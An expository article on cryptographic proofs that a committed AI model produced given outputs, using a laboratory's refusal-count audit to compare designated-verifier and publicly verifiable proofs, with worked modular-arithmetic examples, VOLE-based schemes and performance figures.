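# Designated-verifier and publicly verifiable proofs of model computation: what each assumes and whom each convinces

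## Proofs that a committed model produced a given output

A proof of model computation is cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular output from a particular input. The party that ran the model makes the proof, and someone who has never seen the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) can check it. The research field is called zero-knowledge machine learning. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort the field's work by what a proof certifies: that a developer trained a model as declared, that a model reached a reported score on a declared test set, or that a single output came from running the declared model on an input, which is called inference.

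Such proofs are needed because most people now use AI through a service that someone else runs. The client cannot tell which model wrote the text it receives, as Solberg (2026) observes in *Sable*, nor whether the provider compressed the weights more heavily than advertised or cut the answer short. Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Cryptographic proofs require a great deal of extra computing, and the methods that need less have other limits. Special hardware can attest to the program it ran, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and statistical fingerprints of a computation give only statistical evidence. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, prefer cryptographic proofs because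 they rely on mathematical assumptions rather than on a vendor.

### A refusal test, and the terms it needs

Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model and wants to keep the weights private. It publishes a commitment to them, runs the model on 1,000 harmful test requests, and announces that the model refused at least 950. A fixed program, the detector, reads each answer and marks it as a refusal or not. A regulator, a hired auditor and a member of the public each want to rely on the announcement. A cryptographic proof can make the count trustworthy, but the count still measures only how many answers the detector marked as refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also uses a fixed pattern-based detector to count refusals, and notes that the resulting rates describe refusal behaviour and do not establish safety.

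The prover claims to have done a computation correctly, and the verifier checks that claim. Here the laboratory is the prover, and the regulator might be the verifier. The statement is the public claim being proved, here that the committed model refused at least 950 of the 1,000 requests. The witness is the private data that makes the statement true, here the model's weights and every intermediate number it computed to produce its answers.

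A commitment is a short string that fixes hidden data, so that its author cannot later change the data. To make one, the laboratory might cut the weights into blocks and apply a hash function to each. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. The laboratory then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single value remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. If the laboratory altered even one weight after publishing the final value, the weights would no longer match it. The laboratory can also open the commitment at chosen positions, which means revealing the data there and proving that they match the published value. The commitment does not show what sort of model the weights make up.

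Soundness is the guarantee that a verifier accepts a false statement only with a stated, tiny probability. If the model had refused only 900 requests, the laboratory's attempt to prove 950 refusals would almost certainly fail. The exact probability depends on the system. For Sable, a prover for open language models, Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, in any one round of the proof, assuming an idealised hash function.

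Zero knowledge is the guarantee that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The auditor who checks a zero-knowledge proof of the refusal count learns that the count reached 950 but nothing more about the weights. A system can have either zero knowledge or soundness without the other. Sable's proofs are sound, but each one reveals a little of the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights. FlashProve, the prototype in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights, so a company with a private model could use it.

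With these terms the laboratory's claim can take an exact form. Solberg writes the statement for a single answer as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's computation, W the weights behind a public commitment, x the prompt, y the output, and r a random seed, not of the server's choosing, that settles which words the model samples. Let D be the detector, which gives 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The laboratory then has to prove that it knows weights W that match its published commitment and satisfy

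D(F(W, x₁, r₁)) + D(F(W, x₂, r₂)) + … + D(F(W, x₁₀₀₀, r₁₀₀₀)) ≥ 950.

The prompts, seeds, detector and the number 950 are public. The weights are private, and the laboratory may keep the answers private too.

The word "knows" is needed in that sentence because a commitment reduces billions of weights to one short string. Other sets of weights with the same commitment almost certainly exist, probably including some that refuse every request, even though nobody can find one. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would show very little. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, finds the same weakness in claims about hashed databases and names the usual remedy, knowledge soundness, under which a prover can get a proof accepted only if it holds a witness.

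### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

These proof systems work with a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The usual example is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 7, three times five is 1. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion, which is convenient because each number fits in one machine word.

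Much of a neural network is easy to express in this form, because a layer mostly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Other steps are harder, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. Exponentials take many additions and multiplications to express. Xia and colleagues describe the standard solution, in which a table fixed in advance lists all valid pairs of input and output, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

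Rounding is harder to handle. Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded at each step, and the total error depends on the order in which the chip adds them. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different results in a different batch or with different low-level code, and once one word differs, everything after it may differ too. A proof needs a function with one correct output for each input, so designers replace the model with a version that uses only integers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts even the constants inside softmax to integers.

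The integer version is a slightly different model from the floating-point original. When Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the usual 16-bit version, the two picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. In the refusal test, the integer model produced the 950 refusals, so the proof does not cover what customers get if the laboratory serves them the floating-point original.

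Wrapping around could also let a dishonest prover cheat. If a total passed p, two different whole numbers would leave the same remainder when divided by p, and the prover could substitute the wrong one for the right one while satisfying every equation. In a network of ordinary size, the sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can be near 2²⁹, and other sums come even closer to p. Solberg prevents such cheating in Sable by adding bounds that keep both sides of every equation below p.

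Soundness guarantees that the equations hold, but someone must still make sure that they express the intended claim. Kim points out that if a check is missing, the protocol proves a weaker statement than intended, and a cheater can exploit the gap every time without relying on luck. For example, according to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that the server cut short as a valid, shorter reply, whereas Sable's equations include the rule for when the model stops. This could matter a lot in a refusal test, since a laboratory might end each answer after an apologetic first sentence and never show what the model would have written next. The equations must also include the refusal detector, unless the laboratory publishes the answers and lets others count the refusals.

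### Random challenges in place of a second run

A regulator who held the weights could rerun the 1,000 requests. An interactive proof, in which the prover and verifier exchange messages, gives nearly the same assurance without the weights and with much less work for the verifier, because the verifier asks questions the prover could not predict.

These proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to many variables. If each coordinate of a point is chosen at random from a field with |F| elements, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree there with probability at most d/|F|. A verifier can therefore compare two long lists of numbers by treating each as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating both at one random point, instead of checking every entry. For lists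 of a million numbers and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, the chance of missing a difference is below one in 10³¹. The prover must fix its polynomial before learning the random point, called the challenge, because otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that gives the right value there.

Two protocols turn this fact into a check on a whole network. Sumcheck takes n rounds to check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms. In each round, the prover sends a low-degree polynomial summarizing the remaining terms. The verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random challenge, which halves the problem. A billion terms take about 30 rounds, after which the verifier has a single value left to check. A prover who starts from a false total has to keep sending false polynomials to match it, and will almost certainly be caught at the end. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai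 and Rothblum, chains sumchecks together. It starts with the network's claimed output, and each sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer's values to a claim about the previous layer's, until only claims about the input and the weights remain. The verifier can evaluate the input itself, and for the weights it asks the prover to open the commitment at a random point.

Peng and colleagues note that many systems build on sumcheck or GKR because neural networks are already layered. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar examines a model's weights beforehand and publishes commitments to them. The client's verifier later checks the openings of those commitments and the transcript, which records all messages in the proof. The probability that GKR accepts a false output is a small multiple of 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field from which the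 verifier's random challenges are drawn. A field of two billion elements is too small to keep this probability comfortably low, so Sable does its arithmetic in a field of that size but draws the challenges from a larger field that contains it, with about 2¹²⁴ elements. If a hash function computes the challenges, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover and verifier need not interact.

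All this is now practical for large models, though it still takes a lot of computation. Sable needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. At that rate, 1,000 test requests of the same length would take about 26 hours to prove and just over five hours to check on a single processor core, and the proofs would fill about 130 gibibytes. FlashProve works on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec reports about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, 18.78 megabytes of proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, and 17 seconds to check it, after a 39-minute commitment step that the company performs once per model. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve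 can prove which AI model really answered you*. By default, however, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the window of text, and the option that checks every token of a reply applies a looser standard. A refusal count depends on whole answers, so Sable's figures are probably the better guide for it.

A designated-verifier proof convinces only a particular verifier, because that verifier was present or holds a secret key. Anyone can check a publicly verifiable proof from public information, without contacting the prover. If the laboratory gives the auditor a designated-verifier proof, the regulator and the member of the public have to take the auditor's word for the 950 refusals. A publicly verifiable proof would let each of them check the claim.

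## What separates a designated-verifier proof from a publicly verifiable one

The laboratory could prove its 950 refusals with either kind of proof, using the same model, commitment and test requests. Much of the difference is in who picks the random challenges and how long the verifier must keep them from the prover.

### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices of integers modulo 101. The verifier could recompute AB, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a faster test. The verifier picks a random vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If AB = C, the two always agree. The test takes about 3n² multiplications, so for n = 4,096 the verifier does about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

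Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a dishonest prover announces a C with rows (24, 19) and (43, 50), so its first row is wrong by (5, −3). If the verifier picks r = (3, 5), then A(Br) and Cr both equal (66, 76) modulo 101, and the false product passes because the error cancels: 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0. If the verifier picks r = (3, 6), then A(Br) is (88, 25) and Cr is (85, 25), so the verifier rejects C.

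A prover who knew in advance that r would be (3, 5) could choose the error (5, −3). Larger matrices would give it more freedom, because it could fill in all but one entry of each row of C however it liked and use the remaining entry to make the sum correct.

This trick fails if the verifier draws r after the prover has fixed C. The error (5, −3) then passes only if 5r₁ = 3r₂ modulo 101. For each of the 101 values of r₁, exactly one value of r₂ satisfies the equation, so 101 of the 10,201 possible vectors, or one in 101, let the error through. The same fraction applies to a wrong row of any length, because if all entries of r are fixed except one that multiplies a nonzero error, exactly one value of that entry hides the mistake. If several rows are wrong, the same r must hide all the errors at once, which is no more likely. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/101. Ten independent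 vectors bring this below one in 10²⁰. A single vector would be enough in a field as large as the one from which Sable draws its challenges.

### Unpredictable for a moment, or secret throughout

Once the prover has fixed C, the verifier can make r public, because the prover can no longer use it to cheat. This makes the proof public-coin, meaning that the verifier sends only random values and keeps none of them secret once sent. Sumcheck and GKR are both public-coin, since the verifier's only messages are random field elements.

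One can often recognize a public-coin proof by the inputs to its final check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines a protocol for a committed model in which the prover sends one message, receives a random challenge ρ, and sends a second message. The check takes the public parameters, the commitment, the query, the claimed output, the two messages and ρ. None of these is a secret key, so anyone who has them can run the check. A passing result should convince them only if they also know that ρ came after the first message.

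Other proofs require the verifier to keep its randomness hidden for much longer. Suppose a verifier knows the matrix A and expects to check thousands of claimed products y = Ax. It could choose one random vector s, compute sA once, and then check each product by comparing s·y with (sA)·x, which takes only about 2n multiplications. But the prover produces each y after the verifier has chosen s, so a prover that learned s could add to y any error e for which s·e = 0 and still pass the check. The verifier must therefore keep s secret from the prover for as long as it uses it. Proofs whose soundness depends on this kind of secrecy are called private-coin proofs.

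The verifier's verdicts can reveal such a secret. If y has two entries modulo 101, errors that are multiples of one another pass or fail together, which leaves only 102 cases to try. Exactly one of them passes, unless s is zero. A prover who learns whether the verifier accepted each answer will find that error within 102 attempts and can use it from then on. Guessing would take far too long in a large field, but there are more efficient attacks. In 2018 Couteau and a co-author broke an earlier scheme by sending slightly malformed proofs and extracting the verifier's key from its reactions. They also built proofs that stay sound however much feedback the prover receives.

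In principle, a verifier never needs private coins. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986) that a public-coin proof can replace any private-coin one, with more but still polynomial work for the verifier. We learn little from their result about the prover's work, which matters a great deal when the statement concerns a model with billions of weights. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no general method that treats the original proof as a black box can turn every private-coin proof with an efficient prover and verifier into a public-coin proof that is efficient for both.

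A designated-verifier proof can still be converted into a publicly verifiable one if the conversion changes the proof's internal steps. The main example here is a family of fast private-coin proofs based on VOLE (vector oblivious linear evaluation), a two-party protocol that gives the prover authentication tags on its data and gives the verifier the matching secret key. In *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*, Baum, Braun and colleagues rearrange these proofs so that the prover first commits to the messages it would otherwise have sent relying on the verifier's key staying secret. The verifier announces its random choices only at the end, when they can no longer help the prover cheat. The resulting proof is longer. Over a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, with a soundness error of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the prover sends about three field elements per multiplication,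 compared with one in the best designated-verifier versions.

### Four separate properties

Many descriptions of these systems use "interactive" and "designated-verifier" almost as synonyms, and "non-interactive" and "publicly verifiable" likewise. It helps to separate four properties.

Interaction means the prover has to exchange messages with someone else, or wait for outside input, while it makes the proof. This can be expensive and inconvenient, since both sides may have to stay online for hours.

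Secret verification state is information that the verifier needs to check a proof and must hide from the prover. *Sok*, a survey of VOLE-based proofs by Baum, Dittmer and colleagues (2023), lists the need to store this private state as a drawback of the method, because it makes proving one statement to many verifiers harder. Secret state does not require interaction for each proof, since a verifier can set up a secret key once and then receive each proof as a single message. Couteau treats one-message publicly verifiable proofs as the special case in which the verifier's key is an empty string.

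The public can sometimes rely on a proof even when checking it requires a secret key. *Succinct Publicly-Certifiable Proofs* describes a system in which a prover publishes a proof, a committee whose members share a secret certifies it, and anyone can then check the certificates. Anyone who relies on these certificates has to trust the committee as well as the mathematics.

A proof is transferable if a verifier can hand it to a third party who will then be convinced too. The matrix test lacks this property. If the auditor shows a journalist the false C together with r = (3, 5), the journalist can repeat the arithmetic and find that it agrees, but cannot tell whether the auditor drew r after the prover had fixed C or told the prover r beforehand. Scafuro, Siniscalchi and Visconti (2019), in *Publicly Verifiable Proofs from Blockchains*, call a proof publicly verifiable if anyone can be convinced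 by looking at its transcript. They note that popular interactive proofs typically convince only the verifiers who contributed to the transcript.

Deniability means the prover can later deny having proved anything, because someone else could have made the transcript. In a classic example, the prover shows that it knows a secret number x for which h = gˣ, in a group where nobody can efficiently compute x from h. The prover picks a random k and sends a = gᵏ. The verifier replies with a challenge e, the prover answers d = ex + k, and the verifier checks that gᵈ = hᵉ · a. Anyone can fake this conversation without knowing x, by choosing e and d first and then setting a = gᵈ / hᵉ. The fake passes the check and looks like a real conversation with an honest verifier, so the transcript is no evidence that the prover took part.

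A proof can be neither transferable nor deniable. If the laboratory signs every message in a live run with the auditor, it cannot later deny that it took part. But the signed record does not show an outsider that the model refused 950 requests, because the laboratory may have known the challenges in advance. Even an unsigned GKR run without zero knowledge may be hard to deny, because it includes openings of the weight commitment that probably only someone with the weights could have produced.

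| Proof | Interaction | Secret verification state | Transferable | Deniable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live GKR run with the verifier's own challenges | Yes, over many rounds | No; each challenge must be unpredictable only until the prover has sent the message before it | No | Yes, if the run is zero-knowledge and the prover signs nothing |
| VOLE-based proof | Yes, at least to set up the tags and key | Yes, throughout | No | Usually, since the verifier's key lets it make matching tags itself |
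| Non-interactive proof checked with a secret key | No, a single message once the key is in place | Yes, for as long as the key is in use | No | Usually, if the key also lets its holder make such proofs |
| Fiat–Shamir proof | No | No | Yes | No |
| Live proof with challenges from a public beacon | Yes, the prover waits for each challenge | No | Yes, if a public record shows that each message came before its challenge | No |

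The live GKR run and the beacon proof may use identical calculations and differ only in where the challenges come from, but that difference determines whether an outsider should believe the transcript. The proof checked with a secret key requires no interaction, yet it gives the public no more reason to believe the result than the live run does. Publishing the key afterwards would not help much, because an outsider could not rule out that someone had used it to make the proof. The verifier's ability to forge proofs is central to the definition of designated-verifier proofs that cryptographers proposed in 1996.

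### Does interaction limit a proof to one verifier?

Papers on proofs for machine learning often claim that an interactive proof can convince only a designated verifier. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for disputes over stolen models. The owner of a neural network hides a watermark in it, a signature that shows up in the network's internal values, and later proves that a disputed model contains the watermark without revealing what it is. Several parties to a lawsuit may want to check the proof. *ZKROWNN* states that interactive schemes support only the designated-verifier model, so the prover would need a new proof for each verifier. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) makes the same claim but adds that a prover can turn a public-coin interactive proof into a non-interactive one.

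In an ordinary run, the transcript of a designated-verifier proof convinces only the verifier. Suppose a laboratory proves its refusal count to an auditor in a live GKR run, and the auditor picks the challenges on its own computer. A member of the public who obtains the transcript can repeat every check but cannot rule out that the auditor leaked a challenge to the laboratory in advance. In sumcheck, knowing just the first challenge lets a prover pass with a false total. The prover sends a polynomial that fits the false total but matches the true polynomial at the challenge point. It can then answer every remaining question honestly, and the transcript will pass every check.

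Anyone who distrusts the auditor would therefore have to supply fresh challenges, and the laboratory would have to prove the count again. If each run took the 26 hours that Sable would need for 1,000 long requests, proving the count to ten verifiers separately would take a graphics processor almost eleven days.

The claim fails when the challenges come from a source that outsiders trust. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses public-coin protocols for proofs about privacy-preserving machine learning. Following an earlier proposal by Bell and others, it takes the verifier's random bits from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. Anyone who trusts those bits can examine the transcript and certify the result. The proof is still interactive, since the prover must send a message and wait for a challenge before responding,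 but no particular verifier needs to be present.

Outsiders also need evidence of the order of events. If the laboratory could read r from the beacon before choosing C, it could cheat as in the matrix example, and the beacon's records would still confirm that r was genuine. Outsiders therefore need a public, dated record of each of the prover's messages, or at least of a commitment to it. The blockchain method of Scafuro and colleagues provides both this record and the randomness. The prover posts its first message on a blockchain, waits for several more blocks, derives the challenge from them, and then publishes its answer. Anyone can later look up the first message, the challenge and the answer without contacting the prover.

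This works only if an attacker cannot control the blocks that supply the challenge. A later paper by the same three authors, *Publicly Verifiable Zero Knowledge from (Collapsing) Blockchains*, assumes roughly that, in any long enough sequence of blocks, honest participants randomly generated most of the newly appearing wallet addresses. Soundness depends on this assumption. The zero-knowledge property holds even if every participant in the blockchain eventually becomes dishonest, so a later collapse of the blockchain would not expose the laboratory's weights.

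A more practical objection is that beacons are slow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the beacon that Bell and others proposed, which releases 512 random bits every minute. Each round needs a new release, because otherwise the prover would know the later challenge too early. A GKR proof with 100 layers and 30 rounds per layer would therefore need 3,000 releases, which would take 50 hours. Beacons are much better suited to protocols with only a few rounds.

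Sheybani and colleagues also had good practical reasons for wanting a single message. A proof for court use should be simple to run, and theirs is about 128 bytes long and takes less than a second to check. But a single message does not by itself make a proof convincing to everyone. Their system needs a trusted setup, which generates public parameters once and also produces a secret that would let anyone holding it forge proofs. They allow either a trusted third party or the verifier to run the setup. If the verifier ran it, everyone else would have to trust that the verifier had destroyed the secret.

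An auditor can also make a live run transferable without the laboratory's consent. It can compute each challenge by hashing the statement and all the messages so far, instead of drawing the challenge at random. The laboratory would see nothing unusual, because the output of a good hash function looks random. The auditor would then in effect hold a Fiat–Shamir proof, which it could show to anyone. A laboratory that wants to convince only the auditor therefore cannot rely on a live public-coin run alone. It would have to make the auditor commit to its challenges before the run begins, or use a proof that the auditor could have forged.

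## Proofs checked with a secret key held by the verifier

A proof that the auditor could have forged still convinces the auditor, who knows they didn't forge it. In proofs based on VOLE, the auditor's secret key makes forgery possible, so a laboratory that obtained the key could forge a proof of 950 refusals that never happened.

### A tag for every private number

In a VOLE-based proof, the prover holds a tag M for each private number x in the computation, and the verifier holds a matching key K. The survey by Baum and colleagues gives the relation between them, with all arithmetic in a finite field, as

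K = M − Δx.

The prover knows x and M. The verifier knows K, which is different for each number, and the global key Δ, which stays the same for the whole proof.

For example, if Δ = 37, x = 5 and the tag M = 12, the verifier's key is 12 − 37 × 5 = −173, which is 29 modulo 101. To reveal x later, the prover sends 5 and 12, and the verifier checks that the same calculation gives its key, 29. Until then the verifier learns nothing about x, because every value of x has a tag that matches the key, such as 29 for x = 0 and 66 for x = 1.

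Suppose the prover instead claims that x is 6. It needs a tag M′ for which M′ − 6Δ equals K. Since K is 12 − 5Δ, the only tag that works is 12 + Δ. The prover's own numbers are consistent with all 101 possible values of Δ, so it has to guess, and it succeeds with probability 1/101. A prover that knew Δ = 37 would compute the tag 49, and the verifier would accept it because 49 − 37 × 6 is 29 modulo 101, which equals K.

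If the key leaks, the proof system is no longer sound, because the prover can change any number at any step of the computation and adjust the tag to match. A larger field makes a lucky guess much less likely but does not protect against a leak.

The two sides must create these matching numbers without showing them to each other. In one method from the survey, the verifier encrypts Δ with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The prover uses the ciphertext to compute an encryption of M − Δx, and the verifier decrypts the result. This would take far too much communication for billions of numbers, so current systems create a small batch, and each side expands its share into a much longer one on its own computer. The expansion is secure if learning parity with noise is hard. This problem is close to decoding a random error-correcting code, and cryptographers currently believe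 that even quantum computers cannot solve it efficiently.

This preparation gives the prover tags on random numbers, so the two sides can do it before anyone chooses the test requests. To replace a random number r with an actual value x, the prover sends x − r, and the verifier subtracts Δ(x − r) from its key. If r is 80 with tag 12, the verifier starts with the key 82. For x = 5, the prover sends 5 − 80, which is 26 modulo 101, and the verifier computes 82 − 37 × 26, which gives 29 as before. The verifier learns nothing about the 5 from the 26, because r was random.

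### Additions are free, and multiplications need a check

Suppose the prover also holds a second number, y = 8, with tag 20, which makes the verifier's key 27. To add x and y, the prover adds its two numbers and their tags, and the verifier adds its two keys. The results satisfy K = M − Δx with x + y in place of x, and the two sides exchange no messages.

| Quantity | Prover's number | Prover's tag | Verifier's key |
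|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 12 | 29 |
| y | 8 | 20 | 27 |
| x + y | 13 | 32 | 56 |
| z, claimed to be xy | 40 | 3 | 38 |

For the same reason, multiplying by a public constant requires no communication. A neural network layer with public weights therefore requires none if it only multiplies its inputs by those weights and adds up the results.

In the refusal test the weights are private, so the prover has to show that one private number is the product of two others. It first authenticates the result z as a new number, here 40 with tag 3. The verifier then combines its keys into K_x·K_y + Δ·K_z. Replacing each key with M − Δx and collecting powers of Δ gives

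M_x·M_y − Δ(x·M_y + y·M_x − M_z) + Δ²(xy − z).

If z = xy, the last term vanishes, leaving a linear expression in Δ. The prover knows its two coefficients, 38 and 92 in the example, and sends them to the verifier. The verifier has already computed 29 × 27 + 37 × 38 = 68 modulo 101, and finds that 38 − 92 × 37 is also 68 modulo 101.

If the prover instead claims that z is 41, still with tag 3, the verifier's key for z becomes 1 and its combined value becomes 12, so the same coefficients fail. The prover could send different coefficients, but any it sends define a line in Δ, while the verifier's value is now quadratic in Δ. The two can agree for at most two of the 101 possible values of Δ. In a field with |F| elements, the error probability is therefore at most 2/|F|.

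QuickSilver, a widely used protocol from 2021, checks all the multiplications of a computation together. Once the prover has fixed every number, the verifier sends one random value χ. Both sides then add up the separate checks, weighted by successive powers of χ. The prover sends only two coefficients for the total, adding a random mask first because the bare coefficients would reveal something about the private numbers. Anyone may learn χ once the verifier has sent it, as in a public-coin proof, but Δ must stay secret throughout.

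Baum and colleagues give QuickSilver's error probability for n multiplications as (n + 3)/q, where q is the number of possible values of Δ. With a billion multiplications and q near 2⁶¹, a false claim passes about once in 2.3 billion attempts. That may be too often for a claim that a laboratory has a strong motive to fake. If the two sides draw Δ from a field of about 2¹²² elements, the probability falls to about one in 5 × 10²⁷.

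*Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications* (Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky, 2021) presents the same algebra as geometry. The prover draws a line, 12 − 5t in the example, and the verifier sees only the point at t = 37. One of the paper's two protocols uses no hash function. For each multiplication, the prover authenticates one extra number, which turns the leftover line into a constant. The prover can predict this constant, so it multiplies together the constants from a batch of b multiplications and sends only the product. The error probability is 2b/|F|, and the prover sends 2 + 1/b field elements per multiplication. Once the tags are in place, this protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The other protocol needs only about one element per multiplication, but its security argument treats a hash function as truly random, an idealisation known as the random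 oracle model.

Freivalds's idea from the previous section also reduces the number of multiplications to check in a large private matrix product. Suppose W and X are private 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, and the prover claims that their product is Y. The usual method of computing the product takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. With Freivalds's idea, the verifier announces two random vectors, s and r, after the prover has fixed all three matrices, and the two sides compare sWXr with sYr. Computing sW, Xr and sYr takes only additions and multiplications by public constants, which need no separate check. This leaves only the 1,024 private products used to multiply sW by Xr.

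The computation outputs 1 if the detector counted at least 950 refusals and 0 otherwise. The prover sends this output with its tag and keeps everything earlier in the computation hidden.

### How verdicts can give away the key

An auditor's job is to announce its verdicts, and each verdict depends on its secret key, so the verdicts can leak information about the key even if the auditor stores it securely. In the previous section, a prover found a two-entry secret by trial and error, and some designated-verifier schemes leak the key far faster.

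In *Reusable Non-Interactive Secure Computation*, Chase, Dodis and colleagues explain the weakness in schemes that rely on oblivious transfer. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver reads one, without the sender learning which one or the receiver seeing the other. A designated-verifier proof can use many such transfers in parallel, with the prover as sender. The verifier's key is then a list of choice bits, one for each transfer, and it stays the same from proof to proof.

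A dishonest prover starts with a true statement and an honest proof, and corrupts one of the two messages in the first transfer. If the verifier rejects, it must have read the corrupted message, so the prover learns one bit of the key. If the verifier accepts, either it read the other message or the proof tolerates a few errors. In the second case, the prover keeps corrupting messages until the verdict changes. In the simplest case, 128 corrupted proofs are enough to learn a 128-bit key, which would take up to 2¹²⁸ guesses to find by brute force. The prover then knows which messages the verifier will read and can build a proof of a false statement that looks right in those places.

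The auditor could discard its key after the first rejection. The prover would then have to guess every bit correctly to avoid being caught, so its chance of learning the whole key would be only one in 2¹²⁸. But every rejection, including one caused by a damaged file, would force the two sides to repeat the setup. Chase and colleagues show that the weakness is inherent in a broad class of proofs built only on oblivious transfer.

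VOLE over a large field leaks much less. In the example, a prover that claims x = 6 with the tag 50 and is rejected learns only that Δ is not 38. A failed multiplication check rules out at most two values. Modulo 101, the prover could soon find Δ by elimination, but in a field of 2⁶¹ elements, a million rejections would rule out less than a trillionth of the possible values.

The formal requirement, called reusable soundness, is that a false statement remains almost impossible to prove even for a prover that has submitted many proofs, honest or malformed, and seen the verdict on each. Dittmer and colleagues give a condition that makes this easy to verify for their proofs. For any statement and any line the prover might choose, the probability of acceptance, taken over the random choice of the key, must be either exactly 1 or at most a tiny number ε. The prover can then predict nearly every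 verdict, so seeing the verdict tells it almost nothing about the key. The corrupted transfer violates this condition because the verifier may accept with probability one half, in which case the verdict reveals a full bit.

Not every one-message designated-verifier scheme has this property. According to Couteau and a co-author, users of the earlier schemes had to replace the keys after a number of proofs that grows only logarithmically with the security level. Many of those schemes gave the prover an encrypted challenge in advance and let it compute its answer under the encryption. The repair hides the challenge more thoroughly by using a very large whole number e as the verifier's secret. The public key reveals at most the remainder when e is divided by one number, while the checks depend on the remainder when e is divided by another. The two divisors share no common factor, so the first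 remainder reveals practically nothing about the second. A false proof can therefore pass only if the second remainder has one particular value, and even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot find out that remainder.

One-time proofs need weaker assumptions than reusable ones. Quach, Rothblum and Wichs (2022), in *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*, point out that any public-key encryption scheme is enough for a designated-verifier proof of a single statement. They build reusable proofs from the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, which says roughly that nobody can efficiently compute gᵃᵇ from g, gᵃ and gᵇ. Ghosal, Komargodski and Waters (2025), in *Reusable Designated Verifier NIZK from Lossy Trapdoor Functions*, build them from lossy trapdoor functions instead, and their proofs hide the witness even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. Both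 papers show which assumptions are sufficient, but neither offers a practical way to prove a run of a large model.

Who generates the verifier's key also matters to the laboratory. In the basic model of Quach and colleagues, a trusted third party generates it. If the auditor generated it instead, it might choose a malformed key that makes the proofs reveal something about the weights. Quach and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of proof that remains zero-knowledge even when the verifier chooses its key maliciously, and they construct it from a stronger variant of the same assumption. A laboratory with valuable weights should probably insist on this stronger kind of proof, unless it trusts the auditor or a third party to generate the key honestly.

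### Measured performance, 2021 to 2026

People accept a proof that convinces only one verifier mainly because it takes less time and memory to make. According to Weng (2024), *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, VOLE-based systems generate proofs 10 to 1,000 times faster than the main publicly verifiable ones. They also need little memory, because the prover can work through a computation step by step and discard each number once no later step depends on it. A laptop can therefore prove statements that would otherwise need a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

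Scholl, who co-wrote the VOLE survey, reports in slides that QuickSilver checks 4.8 million multiplications per second on one processor thread and 8.9 million on four. These figures are for a local network and include setup.

*Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) was the first work in this family to handle a large neural network. It used QuickSilver's methods to prove that ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers and 42.5 million parameters, had produced a given result for a private image. The proof took 28 minutes with private weights and 5 minutes with public ones. Private weights take longer partly because the proof must cover multiplications that need no proof when the weights are public, and partly because the weights must be tied to a public commitment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, fell by 0.02%.

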